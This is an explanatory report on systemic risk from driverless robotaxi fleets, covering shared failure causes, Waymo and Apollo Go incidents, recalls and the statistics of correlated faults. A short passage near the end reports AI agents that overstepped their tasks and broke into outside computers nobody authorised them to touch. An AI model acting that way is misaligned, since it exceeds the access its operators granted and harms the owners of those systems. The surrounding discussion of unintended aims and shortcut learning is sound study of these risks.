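# Systemic risk when cities depend on AI systems working as intended, with autonomous vehicle fleets as the main example

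## What a city relies on when it relies on driverless cars

In a city that depends on automated systems, systemic risk is the risk that failures coincide or spread until a whole service stops. Robotaxi fleets are the clearest current example. Companies in the United States and China now carry passengers in thousands of driverless cars. At least twice, a large part of a company's fleet has stopped at once. This happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and in Wuhan in March 2026, when over a hundred cars froze in traffic, as Gioino recounts in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

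An automated driving system is the software, sensors and computers that drive a car without a human driver. A robotaxi fleet is a group of driverless taxis that one operator runs on shared software, maps, servers and staff. Sharing these keeps down the cost of each car, but it also means that all the fleet's passengers depend on the same systems and people.

### One trip and what it needs

A rider orders a car through an app, and the operator's dispatch servers match the order to a free car and send it a destination. The car has a charged battery because depot staff plugged it in. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* lists these workers and remote operators among the expenses of a growing fleet, in addition to the cars.

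A driverless car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detect what surrounds it, and the driving software uses their readings to steer and brake. The software also uses a map that the operator made beforehand. When Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, enters a new city, human drivers first chart the streets, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At junctions the car reads the traffic signals, which belong to the city and run on the city's electricity. A mobile network connects the car to the operator throughout the drive.

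Every automated driving system is designed to work only on certain roads, in certain weather and under other set conditions, which together are called its operational design domain. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) examines fleets of "Level 4" cars, the industry's label for cars that do all the driving themselves within such a domain. It notes that a developer may restrict these cars to a mapped area or keep them below a certain speed. Operators often change these limits. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began letting them back at the end of July. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company enlarged its service areas in five regions by that amount within a week.

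A driverless car that reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for during a trip, or detects a fault, has no driver to take over. Its designers therefore have it seek a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state. Ideally it stops in a parking space, but it may stop in a traffic lane. The definition considers the risk of a crash, but not how long the stopped car blocks traffic.

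When a driverless car needs help, for example at a lane closed by cones, advice is often enough. Remote assistance staff answer the car's queries or advise it, usually without steering it. Waymo's reports to its Californian regulator, which Hubbard analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), list 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which remote staff helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides. Spread evenly, that is some 1,760 a day, or a little more than one a minute for the whole state. A modest staff can handle that rate as long as the cars run into trouble at different times.

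Some problems need a person on site. Waymo's cars cannot close a door that a passenger has left open, and Gioino reports that the company has hired DoorDash couriers to shut them. A stalled car needs a roadside crew. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes one rider's account of a failed trip in Wuhan, in which the rider could call for help and get out of the car, but the crew did not arrive in time. The car stopped just after a turn, and the screen displayed a request to stay belted in and a five-minute wait time for staff. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the rider pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed the network and offered a refund. The door button still worked, and the rider walked away.

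When an operator's crews are late, people it does not employ have to do the work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that police and other responders were having to move stopped robotaxis themselves. She called them "a default roadside assistance" and said the arrangement was not tenable. A city that relies on driverless cars therefore also relies on these responders, whether or not anyone planned it.

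The table sorts the parts by how many cars depend on each at once. Details differ between operators, so the table shows the usual pattern.

| Part of the service | Who depends on it at once |
|---|---|
| Sensors, onboard computers, brakes | One car, though all cars of a model have the same design |
| Driving software | Every car that runs the same version, often the whole fleet |
| Map | All the operator's cars in a city |
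| Dispatch servers | The whole fleet, or all its cars in a region |
| Mobile network | All the operator's cars in an area, and everyone else's phones |
| Remote assistance | The whole fleet, through a common pool of staff |
| Depots and chargers | The operator's cars in one city |
| Traffic signals | All traffic in the area |
| Roadside crews | The operator's cars in one city, with police and firefighters behind them |

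Only the top row includes anything that cars don't share. Ma and colleagues divide the same service into three decision-making centres (the cars, a fleet operations centre and a maintenance centre) and find 20 broad ways it can become dangerous. Some start with a technical failure, some with a human error and others with an unsafe interaction between parts. They stress that the communication link between the cars and the remote staff has to be reliable and secure.

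### Component risk and systemic risk

Component risk is the risk that one part fails. A simple calculation shows how it differs from systemic risk. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 breaks down on one day in a thousand, independently of the others, an average of one car stops per day. Ten or more cars would stop on the same day only about once in nine million days, or roughly 25,000 years.

In a second fleet of 1,000 cars, no car ever breaks down on its own, but all of them need one server, which fails on one day in a thousand. The average is again one stopped car per day, but no cars stop on 999 of those days and all 1,000 stop on the remaining day. Anyone who judged the two fleets by breakdowns per car would rate them equal.

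Engineers call the server's breakdown a common-cause failure, meaning that several components fail from one shared cause, such as a lost server or a faulty update. Here it causes a fleet-wide failure, in which a large share of one operator's cars stop or malfunction at about the same time. A city with a few tow trucks can cope with the first fleet indefinitely. The second fleet would run for almost three years on average between failures, so the city would have little reason to keep the tow trucks.

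### The assumption, and three ways it fails

When a city relies on driverless cars, its planners, riders and emergency services act as if the cars will do what their designers intend.

These people assume the software will work when they decide what to permit and what to leave unprepared, though few would claim that it never errs. Planners make this assumption when they open more streets. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties in August 2026, and Shenzhen amended its rules so that it could explore opening the entire city to robotaxis, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Waymo lets teenagers aged 13 and over ride without an adult in eight cities, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and parents who agree to this count on the car to finish the trip or at least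 stop somewhere sensible. An ambulance driver who turns into a narrow street counts on any robotaxi there to make way. Carroll's complaint suggests that San Francisco's responders have begun to lose this confidence.

A system's intended behaviour is what its designers want it to do. What they specify can differ from this, and what the system does on the street alongside a thousand copies of itself can differ from both. The assumption that the system works as intended can fail at either point.

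**The system does not do what was specified.** The designers specified that the car must yield to a fire engine, but it does not, because a sensor has failed or the software has mistaken the fire engine for a parked lorry. This is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The requirement was sound, so engineers can test the car against it, find the fault and fix it.

**The specification was wrong.** The car follows the rules its designers wrote, but the rules produce behavior the designers don't want. "If unsure, stop" is a sensible rule on a quiet street, but it can leave a car blocking the exit of a fire station. Designers can only write rules for situations they think of, and a service that spreads to new cities meets others. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep running into events they have "no script to handle". Testing against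 the specification does not reveal a bad rule, because the car would pass. Somebody has to notice that the rule is bad, usually after it has caused trouble.

**Behavior that is sensible for one car can block junctions when hundreds of cars do it at once.** Suppose every car stops at a junction with dead signals and waits for remote staff to confirm that it may cross. For one car this is prudent and takes perhaps half a minute. If the signals fail across half a city, hundreds of cars wait for the same few people and block the junctions. Every car has done what its designers specified, and what they would have wanted from a single car. Even a thorough test of one car will not reveal this problem. The San Francisco blackout is the nearest thing to a real case.

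Outsiders often cannot tell whether driverless cars have malfunctioned or worked as designed. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting, Gioino reports. The software may have failed to recognise the ambulances, or it may have recognised them but had no useful rule for a street full of them. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage is even less clear. Local authorities blamed a "system error", according to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), while an industry insider cited by FintecDaily suspected that the cars had stopped by design, for a safety self-check. A malfunction calls for a patch, but if a hundred cars correctly followed a rule that stops them in the road, either the rule or the number of cars that can act on it at once has to change.

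### How large the fleets are

Waymo runs the largest of the fleets with recent published figures. It had about 4,000 cars in autumn 2026 and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to UA.News, which relayed a report by the news site Semafor citing people familiar with Waymo's plans. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that it served 14 cities at the start of September, and Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports 15 by the end of October. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and more than 500,000 later in the year, up from about 50,000 in May 2024.

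Waymo's cars are concentrated in a few cities. The company does not publish numbers by city, but Bloomberg estimates that it has over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in Denver and San Antonio (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). Rides are similarly concentrated, with California alone accounting for about 357,000 a week in September, according to Hubbard's figures.

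The size of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is harder to establish. Baidu (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that the service was in 30 cities as of October, but that count includes places such as London, where the cars are still on trial. EFE reported in July that it had "hundreds" of vehicles in more than ten cities. As a rough comparison, Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the quarter, while Waymo adds around 50 million miles, or 80 million kilometres, in the same span. The quarter was poor for Apollo Go because its Wuhan service, suspended from the start of April, resumed only in August and only in some outlying districts. But Baidu's total may overstate driverless travel, because the company's "autonomous" distance has included driving that was not fully driverless. By mid-2026, about 240 million of its 350 million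 autonomous kilometres had been fully driverless.

Pony AI, another Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). In Guangzhou, its robotaxis serve a continuous area of more than 1,000 square kilometres.

These numbers are small beside the traffic of a large city. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If all vehicles in the state drive about 300 billion miles a year, Waymo's share at that rate is less than a twentieth of one per cent. Its share in San Francisco must be well above that, but even fifty times the state average would be only about 2 per cent. Bloomberg's estimates imply between one and two Waymo cars per square kilometre of the San Francisco service area, and about three in Los Angeles. Nearly half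 of the miles were driven with no rider aboard, so fewer people would have been stranded at any moment than the number of cars suggests.

Because of this, no one has yet observed what happens when ten thousand driverless cars stop in one city. The fleets that have stopped so far had at most about a thousand cars in the affected city, on streets where people drove nearly all the other vehicles.

The driving record also provides less evidence about fleet-wide failures than about individual crashes. Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to El Español. That is a substantial sample for crashes, which happen to cars one at a time. But the failure rate of a system that the whole fleet shares should be measured over the time the system has run, not the miles driven. A thousand cars that run for a year on one dispatch system provide one year of evidence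 about how often that system fails, and operators have only a few such years of experience.

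## How an AI driver departs from what its designers intended

Nobody has written out in full how a robotaxi should drive. Engineers write rules for some of its behaviour, and the rest comes from neural networks, which are programs whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until their output matches a large set of examples. The more of the driving comes from examples, the harder it is for the designers to check, before the car is on the road, that it will drive as they intended.

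### Written rules and learned parts

The older design divides the work into steps. A perception network turns the camera, radar and lidar readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type such as "cyclist" or "bus". A prediction network estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner then generates possible paths for the car and gives each one a penalty, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, in which each c measures something the designers want to avoid, such as passing close to a pedestrian or holding up traffic, and each w is the weight they attach to it. The car takes the path with the lowest penalty. Engineers can set the weights by hand or have a computer fit them to recordings of human driving.

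A newer design replaces these steps with a single network, trained largely on recordings of human drivers, that receives the sensor readings and outputs a path. Tesla and the British company Wayve build their systems mostly this way. Waymo's filings with its federal regulator mention separate features for particular situations and a separate method of prediction, so Waymo still keeps at least some of the steps separate.

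If a written rule makes the car stop at a red light, an engineer can find the lines of code responsible and a colleague can check them against the requirement, but a learned component has no such lines. To meet the requirement "recognise a school bus", developers train a network on thousands of labelled pictures. Training spreads what the network learns across millions or billions of numbers, none of which stands for a bus. Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner argued in 2017 that this undermines ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics, which assumes that software behaves predictably. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their case. Developers can still test the network in many situations and count its errors, but the resulting error rate covers only the situations they tried. Checking is harder still if a single network does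 all the driving, because there may be no list of detected objects to inspect when the car does something odd.

### Faults and unfamiliar scenes

Some departures are plain faults. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars after a series of minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The recall covered only software older than a November 2024 release, according to the filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

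A network that performs just as it did in training can also fail when the street contains something its training examples did not cover. Engineers call this distributional shift. Chen and colleagues point out that training recordings come mostly from good weather, so performance may drop in rain or darkness. Unfamiliar objects can also cause failures. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her about six seconds before impact but kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each label implies a different kind of movement, so the software never settled on a prediction of her path that it could use to steer around her. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car.

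Even the company that wrote the software can find it hard to tell whether a car failed to recognise something or recognised it and made a bad choice. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes the behaviour to software that ranked other freeway hazards above the construction zone "and/or" did not recognise the zone. The remedy addressed both possible causes by improving recognition, ranking construction zones higher, and reducing speed whenever the car detects that it may be in one. Waymo told the regulator that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, presumably on a small scale or without riders, since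 the wider return came only at the end of July.

The behaviour recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and again the next day, when another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*; Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

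### The school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its red lights or stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on after stopping, while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it wrote for NHTSA.

Waymo had added features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, these features caused no harm around stopped school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

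This can happen without anyone changing a rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the planner gives a penalty of 20 points for passing a school bus with its lights flashing. The penalty for waiting is 50 points multiplied by the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If the prediction network estimates that probability at 10 per cent, the penalty for waiting is 5 points and the car waits. If a new network estimates it at 60 per cent in the same scene, the penalty is 30 points and the car passes the bus. An engineer reviewing the rule about priority vehicles would find it unchanged, and the new network's predictions may well be better on average.

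Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first event it knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. During October its engineers investigated the rising number of such events and found the cause. The company sent a fix to the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to make this a formal recall, covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and updates them remotely, so none had to visit a workshop. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo counted 12 police citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

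The incidents continued after the fix. The Washington Times reports that Austin's school district had listed 19 by 20 November, five of them from after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Some of those five may involve cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later ones. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 by late January. It also gives a count of nine from Atlanta's schools since May 2025. If any of those nine date from before the August release, the defect in the recall report can't account for them either.

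The same behaviour can recur for a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes a case in Austin. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent remote assistance a query, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The software had correctly kept the car stopped until the agent answered. Waymo apparently already knew that the software could be uncertain about the signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company had met the district in December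 2025 to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions".

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it.

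Waymo maintains, with some grounds, that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's safety chief as saying that human violations in Austin at one time exceeded 10,000 a year. But comparing how dangerous the cars and human drivers are doesn't show whether Waymo can make its cars do what it wants. The company knew exactly which behaviour it wanted, had found a cause and had rewritten the software, and the cars still passed buses for months.

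### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

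In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described a defect that may cause its car to slow but not stop on faster roads when it detects water it may be unable to cross. The system detected the hazard but lacked a response, written or learned, to make the car stop on a fast road. The report doesn't explain why. The designers may have weighed the danger of driving into water against the danger of being hit from behind after stopping in a fast lane, but with puddles rather than floods in mind.

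The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, and its dates go back to March 2022. The software may therefore have had this gap for four years before a flood exposed it.

Waymo's first remedy, made on the day of the incident, was to narrow its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. This did not change how the cars responded to deep water, so it depended on someone predicting the flood. In May, while these restrictions were in force and Waymo was still developing a final remedy, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

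On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents. Even so, one car blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard, and the company paused the service at about 11 a.m. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water. The recall concerned faster roads, so these cases on city streets are not strictly the same defect recurring.

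Better detection of water cannot remove the conflict between stopping for a flood and keeping traffic moving. A car that stops at the edge of a flood does what the San Antonio car should have done, but if it stops in a junction, it also blocks the traffic behind it, as the cars waiting at dark signals did in the San Francisco blackout.

### Shortcuts that pass the tests

A network can learn the wrong thing and still score well. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale described an example in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a Waymo paper about a network that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. One of the network's inputs was the car's own recent motion. In the recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign has already begun to slow, so the network can predict the stop from the slowing alone and ignore the sign.

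Such a network looks excellent when tested on more recordings, because the human driver in each one has already begun to brake. When the network drives, no human begins braking first, so it may never stop at the sign. To fix this, the researchers withheld the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues.

This happened in a laboratory, and the researchers could fix it because they could guess what the network was relying on. Waymo's reports on school buses, floods and construction zones describe no such shortcut in a robotaxi in service. An outsider would struggle to recognise one, though, because on the street it would look like any other missed stop sign.

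### Why testing misses such cases

The school-bus defect appeared so rarely that a reasonable test could have missed it. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 a week, the low end of that range, the cars would have had about 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks between the first and last of the 12 citations, or roughly one citation per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test of 100 staged encounters would have had a 92 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The true rate was probably higher, because many violations go unrecorded and not every bus a car meets has its signals on. But it would have to be many times higher for 100 trials to reveal the defect reliably.

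Deaths are far rarer. If an event happens on average once in N miles, a fleet has to drive about 3N miles without one before its operator can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no worse. At a rate of one in N miles, the chance of seeing none in that distance is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. There is roughly one death per 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock made the general point for the RAND Corporation in 2016, and Chen and colleagues give the upper end of Kalra and Paddock's estimates as hundreds of billions of miles.

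The count is also valid only if the driver stays the same. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles span many software versions, and the miles driven before the August 2025 release were no evidence of how that release would behave around a school bus.

Combinations of conditions make the problem worse. On 4 July 2026, crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures after San Francisco's fireworks stranded about a dozen Waymo cars (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran flat. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars and tow trucks removed others; one car caught fire after driving over fireworks. A robotaxi can encounter a crowd, a closed road or a low battery on any working day, and a developer can test each one separately. But twenty conditions that can each be present or absent form more than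 a million combinations, even without varying the street or the time of day.

Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where a computer can repeat a rare scene thousands of times, but only if someone has thought of the scene. The simulated road users also move as the developers' models predict, and those models may share recordings or assumptions with the software in the car. If both are wrong about when a school bus is trying to pull away, the simulated bus will behave as the car's software predicts, and the car will appear to drive correctly despite its mistake.

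The pass mark can have the same blind spot, because a test that checks only whether the car stops for the bus will pass a car that stops and then sets off again. Waymo's recall report does not describe the tests that the August release passed, so outsiders cannot tell whether either of these things happened. According to the report, monitoring of cars on the road picked up the first event, and the November fix went out after "successful validation". Austin's buses continued to film violations after that fix.

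### Aims that nobody gave the system

Waymo's engineers had given the software the aim of not holding up buses, and in the school-bus defect the software applied that aim in the wrong place. Waymo wrote that the software "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle", which makes the aim sound like the software's own.

A system would depart from its designers' intentions in a different way if it acted, against their wishes, on an aim they had never given it, such as one that training had produced by accident. Nobody has shown a driving system doing this. In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, overstepped the limits of their tasks and broke into outside computers that nobody had told them to touch. A driving system chooses among paths for the next few seconds, so it has far fewer ways to act on an unintended aim.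 The two technologies can overlap, though. In 2024, Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model.

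## Why one fault can reach a whole fleet

A fleet-wide failure requires both a weakness that many cars share and a trigger that sets it off in all of them within minutes. Every car in Waymo's school-bus recall ran the defective software, but the service never stopped, because the cars encountered school buses at different times. Ordinary breakdown statistics show little about how often a shared weakness and such a trigger coincide.

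### Independent and shared faults

Suppose a fleet has N cars and each has a probability p of stopping in a given hour. The average number of stopped cars is Np, whether or not the stops have anything to do with one another. The connection between them affects how far the number strays from that average. Statisticians measure this with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which here equals

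Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The symbol r stands for the correlation between stops by any two cars. It is 0 if one car stopping makes the other no more likely to stop, and 1 if the two always stop together.

The formula above adds the contributions of individual cars and pairs of cars. Each car contributes p(1 − p). Each pair contributes 2rp(1 − p), because two cars that tend to stop together push the total up or down together. A fleet of N cars has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In a large enough fleet, the pairs therefore contribute more than the individual cars, even if the correlation is slight. At r = 0.01, this happens once the fleet passes about 100 cars.

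The table shows the effect for p = 0.001. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in cars.

| Cars in fleet | Average stopped per hour | Standard deviation, independent faults | Standard deviation, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 316 |

If cars fail independently, a larger fleet is more predictable. An operator with 10,000 cars can expect about ten stopped cars an hour, give or take a few, and can hire enough roadside crews to handle them. But if the correlation between cars' faults is 0.01, the spread in the number of stopped cars grows almost as fast as the fleet, so a bigger fleet is no more predictable than one of 1,000.

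The standard deviation still understates the danger. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a probability of 0.001 of stopping in any hour. If the faults are independent, one car stops per hour on average, and the probability of 100 or more stopping in the same hour is less than one in 10¹⁶⁰. If 100 cars do stop in the same hour, the faults were almost certainly not independent.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of each car's failure probability comes from a cause that stops every car. That cause has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each hour, so it stops the whole fleet about once every 11 years. The average is still one stopped car per hour, because individual faults stop 0.99 cars per hour and the shared cause, which stops 1,000 cars once every 100,000 hours, adds 0.01. If the shared cause accounts for 10 per cent of the failure probability, the average remains the same, but the whole fleet stops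 about once every 14 months.

In this example, r is almost exactly the shared cause's portion of the failure probability, 0.01 or 0.1. The standard deviation is 3.3 cars in the first case and 10 in the second. These figures make the risk look smaller than it is, because the shared cause stops every car in a single hour after thousands of ordinary hours, rather than stopping ten extra cars in a typical bad hour.

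Reliability engineers call the shared portion the beta factor, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for backup equipment in nuclear plants. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, suggests values of roughly 1 to 10 per cent for duplicated sensors. Those sensors are separate hardware that engineers have tried to keep independent, whereas the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same program on purpose. However, a real shared cause may stop only some of the cars, so the example is severe. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any actual fleet.

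It would take many years of breakdown records to show that fleet-wide stops are rare. The fleet with a 1 per cent shared cause would have a 92 per cent chance of having no fleet-wide stop in a given year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such stops happen no more than once every 11 years on average, an operator would need about 34 years without one. An outage can also be hard to see in quarterly totals. An extra 1,000 stops in a single evening would have raised Waymo's Californian count of remotely assisted stops for the third quarter of 2026 by only 0.6 per cent.

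### What the cars have in common

Software updates are the most familiar shared cause of failure. A faulty release reaches cars as fast as the operator sends it out, so operators use staged rollouts, which update a small part of the fleet first. This helps if the fault appears early. The school-bus defect appeared within days of the broad release, but a fault that appears only during a flood or a power cut could go unnoticed in every car for months.

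Maps can spread a mistake faster than software does. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), transport researcher Noah Goodall notes that cars may share newly detected details, such as construction barriers, almost in real time. This lets a thousand cars avoid a closed road that only one has seen, but it would also keep them off an open road if that one car mistook a parked trailer for a barrier.

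Server problems stopped a robotaxi fleet well before the outage in Wuhan. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, lost contact with its entire San Francisco fleet for 20 minutes in May 2022, according to internal documents that Wired described that July. Staff could not see where the cars were or speak to the passengers. In June, nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with a server and stopped over a 90-minute period.

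Digital certificates are a less obvious weakness. Cars and servers use these files to prove their identities to each other, and each certificate has an expiry date. If staff forget to renew one, every car that relies on it can lose its connection in the same second, even though nobody has changed the software, no equipment has broken, and a test the day before would have found nothing wrong.

Competing fleets can share a fault if they use the same supplier. Hesai, a Chinese company, makes lidar sensors for both Baidu's and Pony AI's robotaxis. Moving parts in those sensors will wear out in one car at a time, so both operators can keep up with repairs. But a flaw in the sensors' software that is triggered by a particular date could affect both fleets on the same day.

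The learned parts of the driving software are identical in every car that runs the same version. If one car mistakes an unusual traffic light for an advertisement, the next car will probably make the same mistake at the same spot. Human drivers also share some causes of error, such as fog and black ice, but they learned to drive separately, so some will notice what others miss.

Finally, an unusual event outside the cars can affect the whole fleet. A power cut can turn off hundreds of traffic signals at once, and a storm can flood many streets in an afternoon. The fleet can then fail without any faulty component if the cars share a response that is wrong or too slow for the event.

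These causes also combine. If the operator lets a certificate expire, the cars lose their connection. A rule in the driving software then determines whether they keep going, pull over or stop where they are, and therefore how the lapse affects traffic.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant one variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. Researchers call the same kind of dependence on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do harm even without an unexpected failure.

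Kleinberg and Raghavan's main model has two firms that hire in turn from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own evaluators, who are less accurate but whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, which contains the same errors. Its own evaluators would add new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under some conditions each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire weaker applicants than if both had used their own evaluators.

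Robotaxis don't compete for a fixed set of applicants, so this loss of quality does not carry over to them, but the incentive to choose the same system still applies. A city or a taxi company that chooses the driving system with the fewest crashes makes a sound choice, but if the others choose the same one, they will all have the same weaknesses. None of them bears the extra risk that its choice creates for the others.

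Buying from different companies may help less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 AI models that process text. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Driving systems learn from different data than text models do, and each company records much of its own, so the figure is weak evidence about cars. It is still a reason to measure whether suppliers' systems fail independently before relying on them to do so.

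*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents built on one underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve researchers, and the paper is preliminary and gives their own views. They calculate one agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much it can reach. For a fleet of agents, they use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst hour in 10,000. They prove that a shared model sets a minimum for this loss, and that adding more agents never lowers that minimum.

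If cars in the imaginary taxi fleet fail independently, about 7 out of 1,000 stop in the worst of 10,000 hours, or 0.7 per cent. In a fleet of 10,000, about 25 stop, or 0.25 per cent, so the larger fleet is safer in this respect. But if a tenth of the failure probability comes from a cause that stops every car at once, the worst hour is the one when that cause occurs, and all the cars stop in either fleet.

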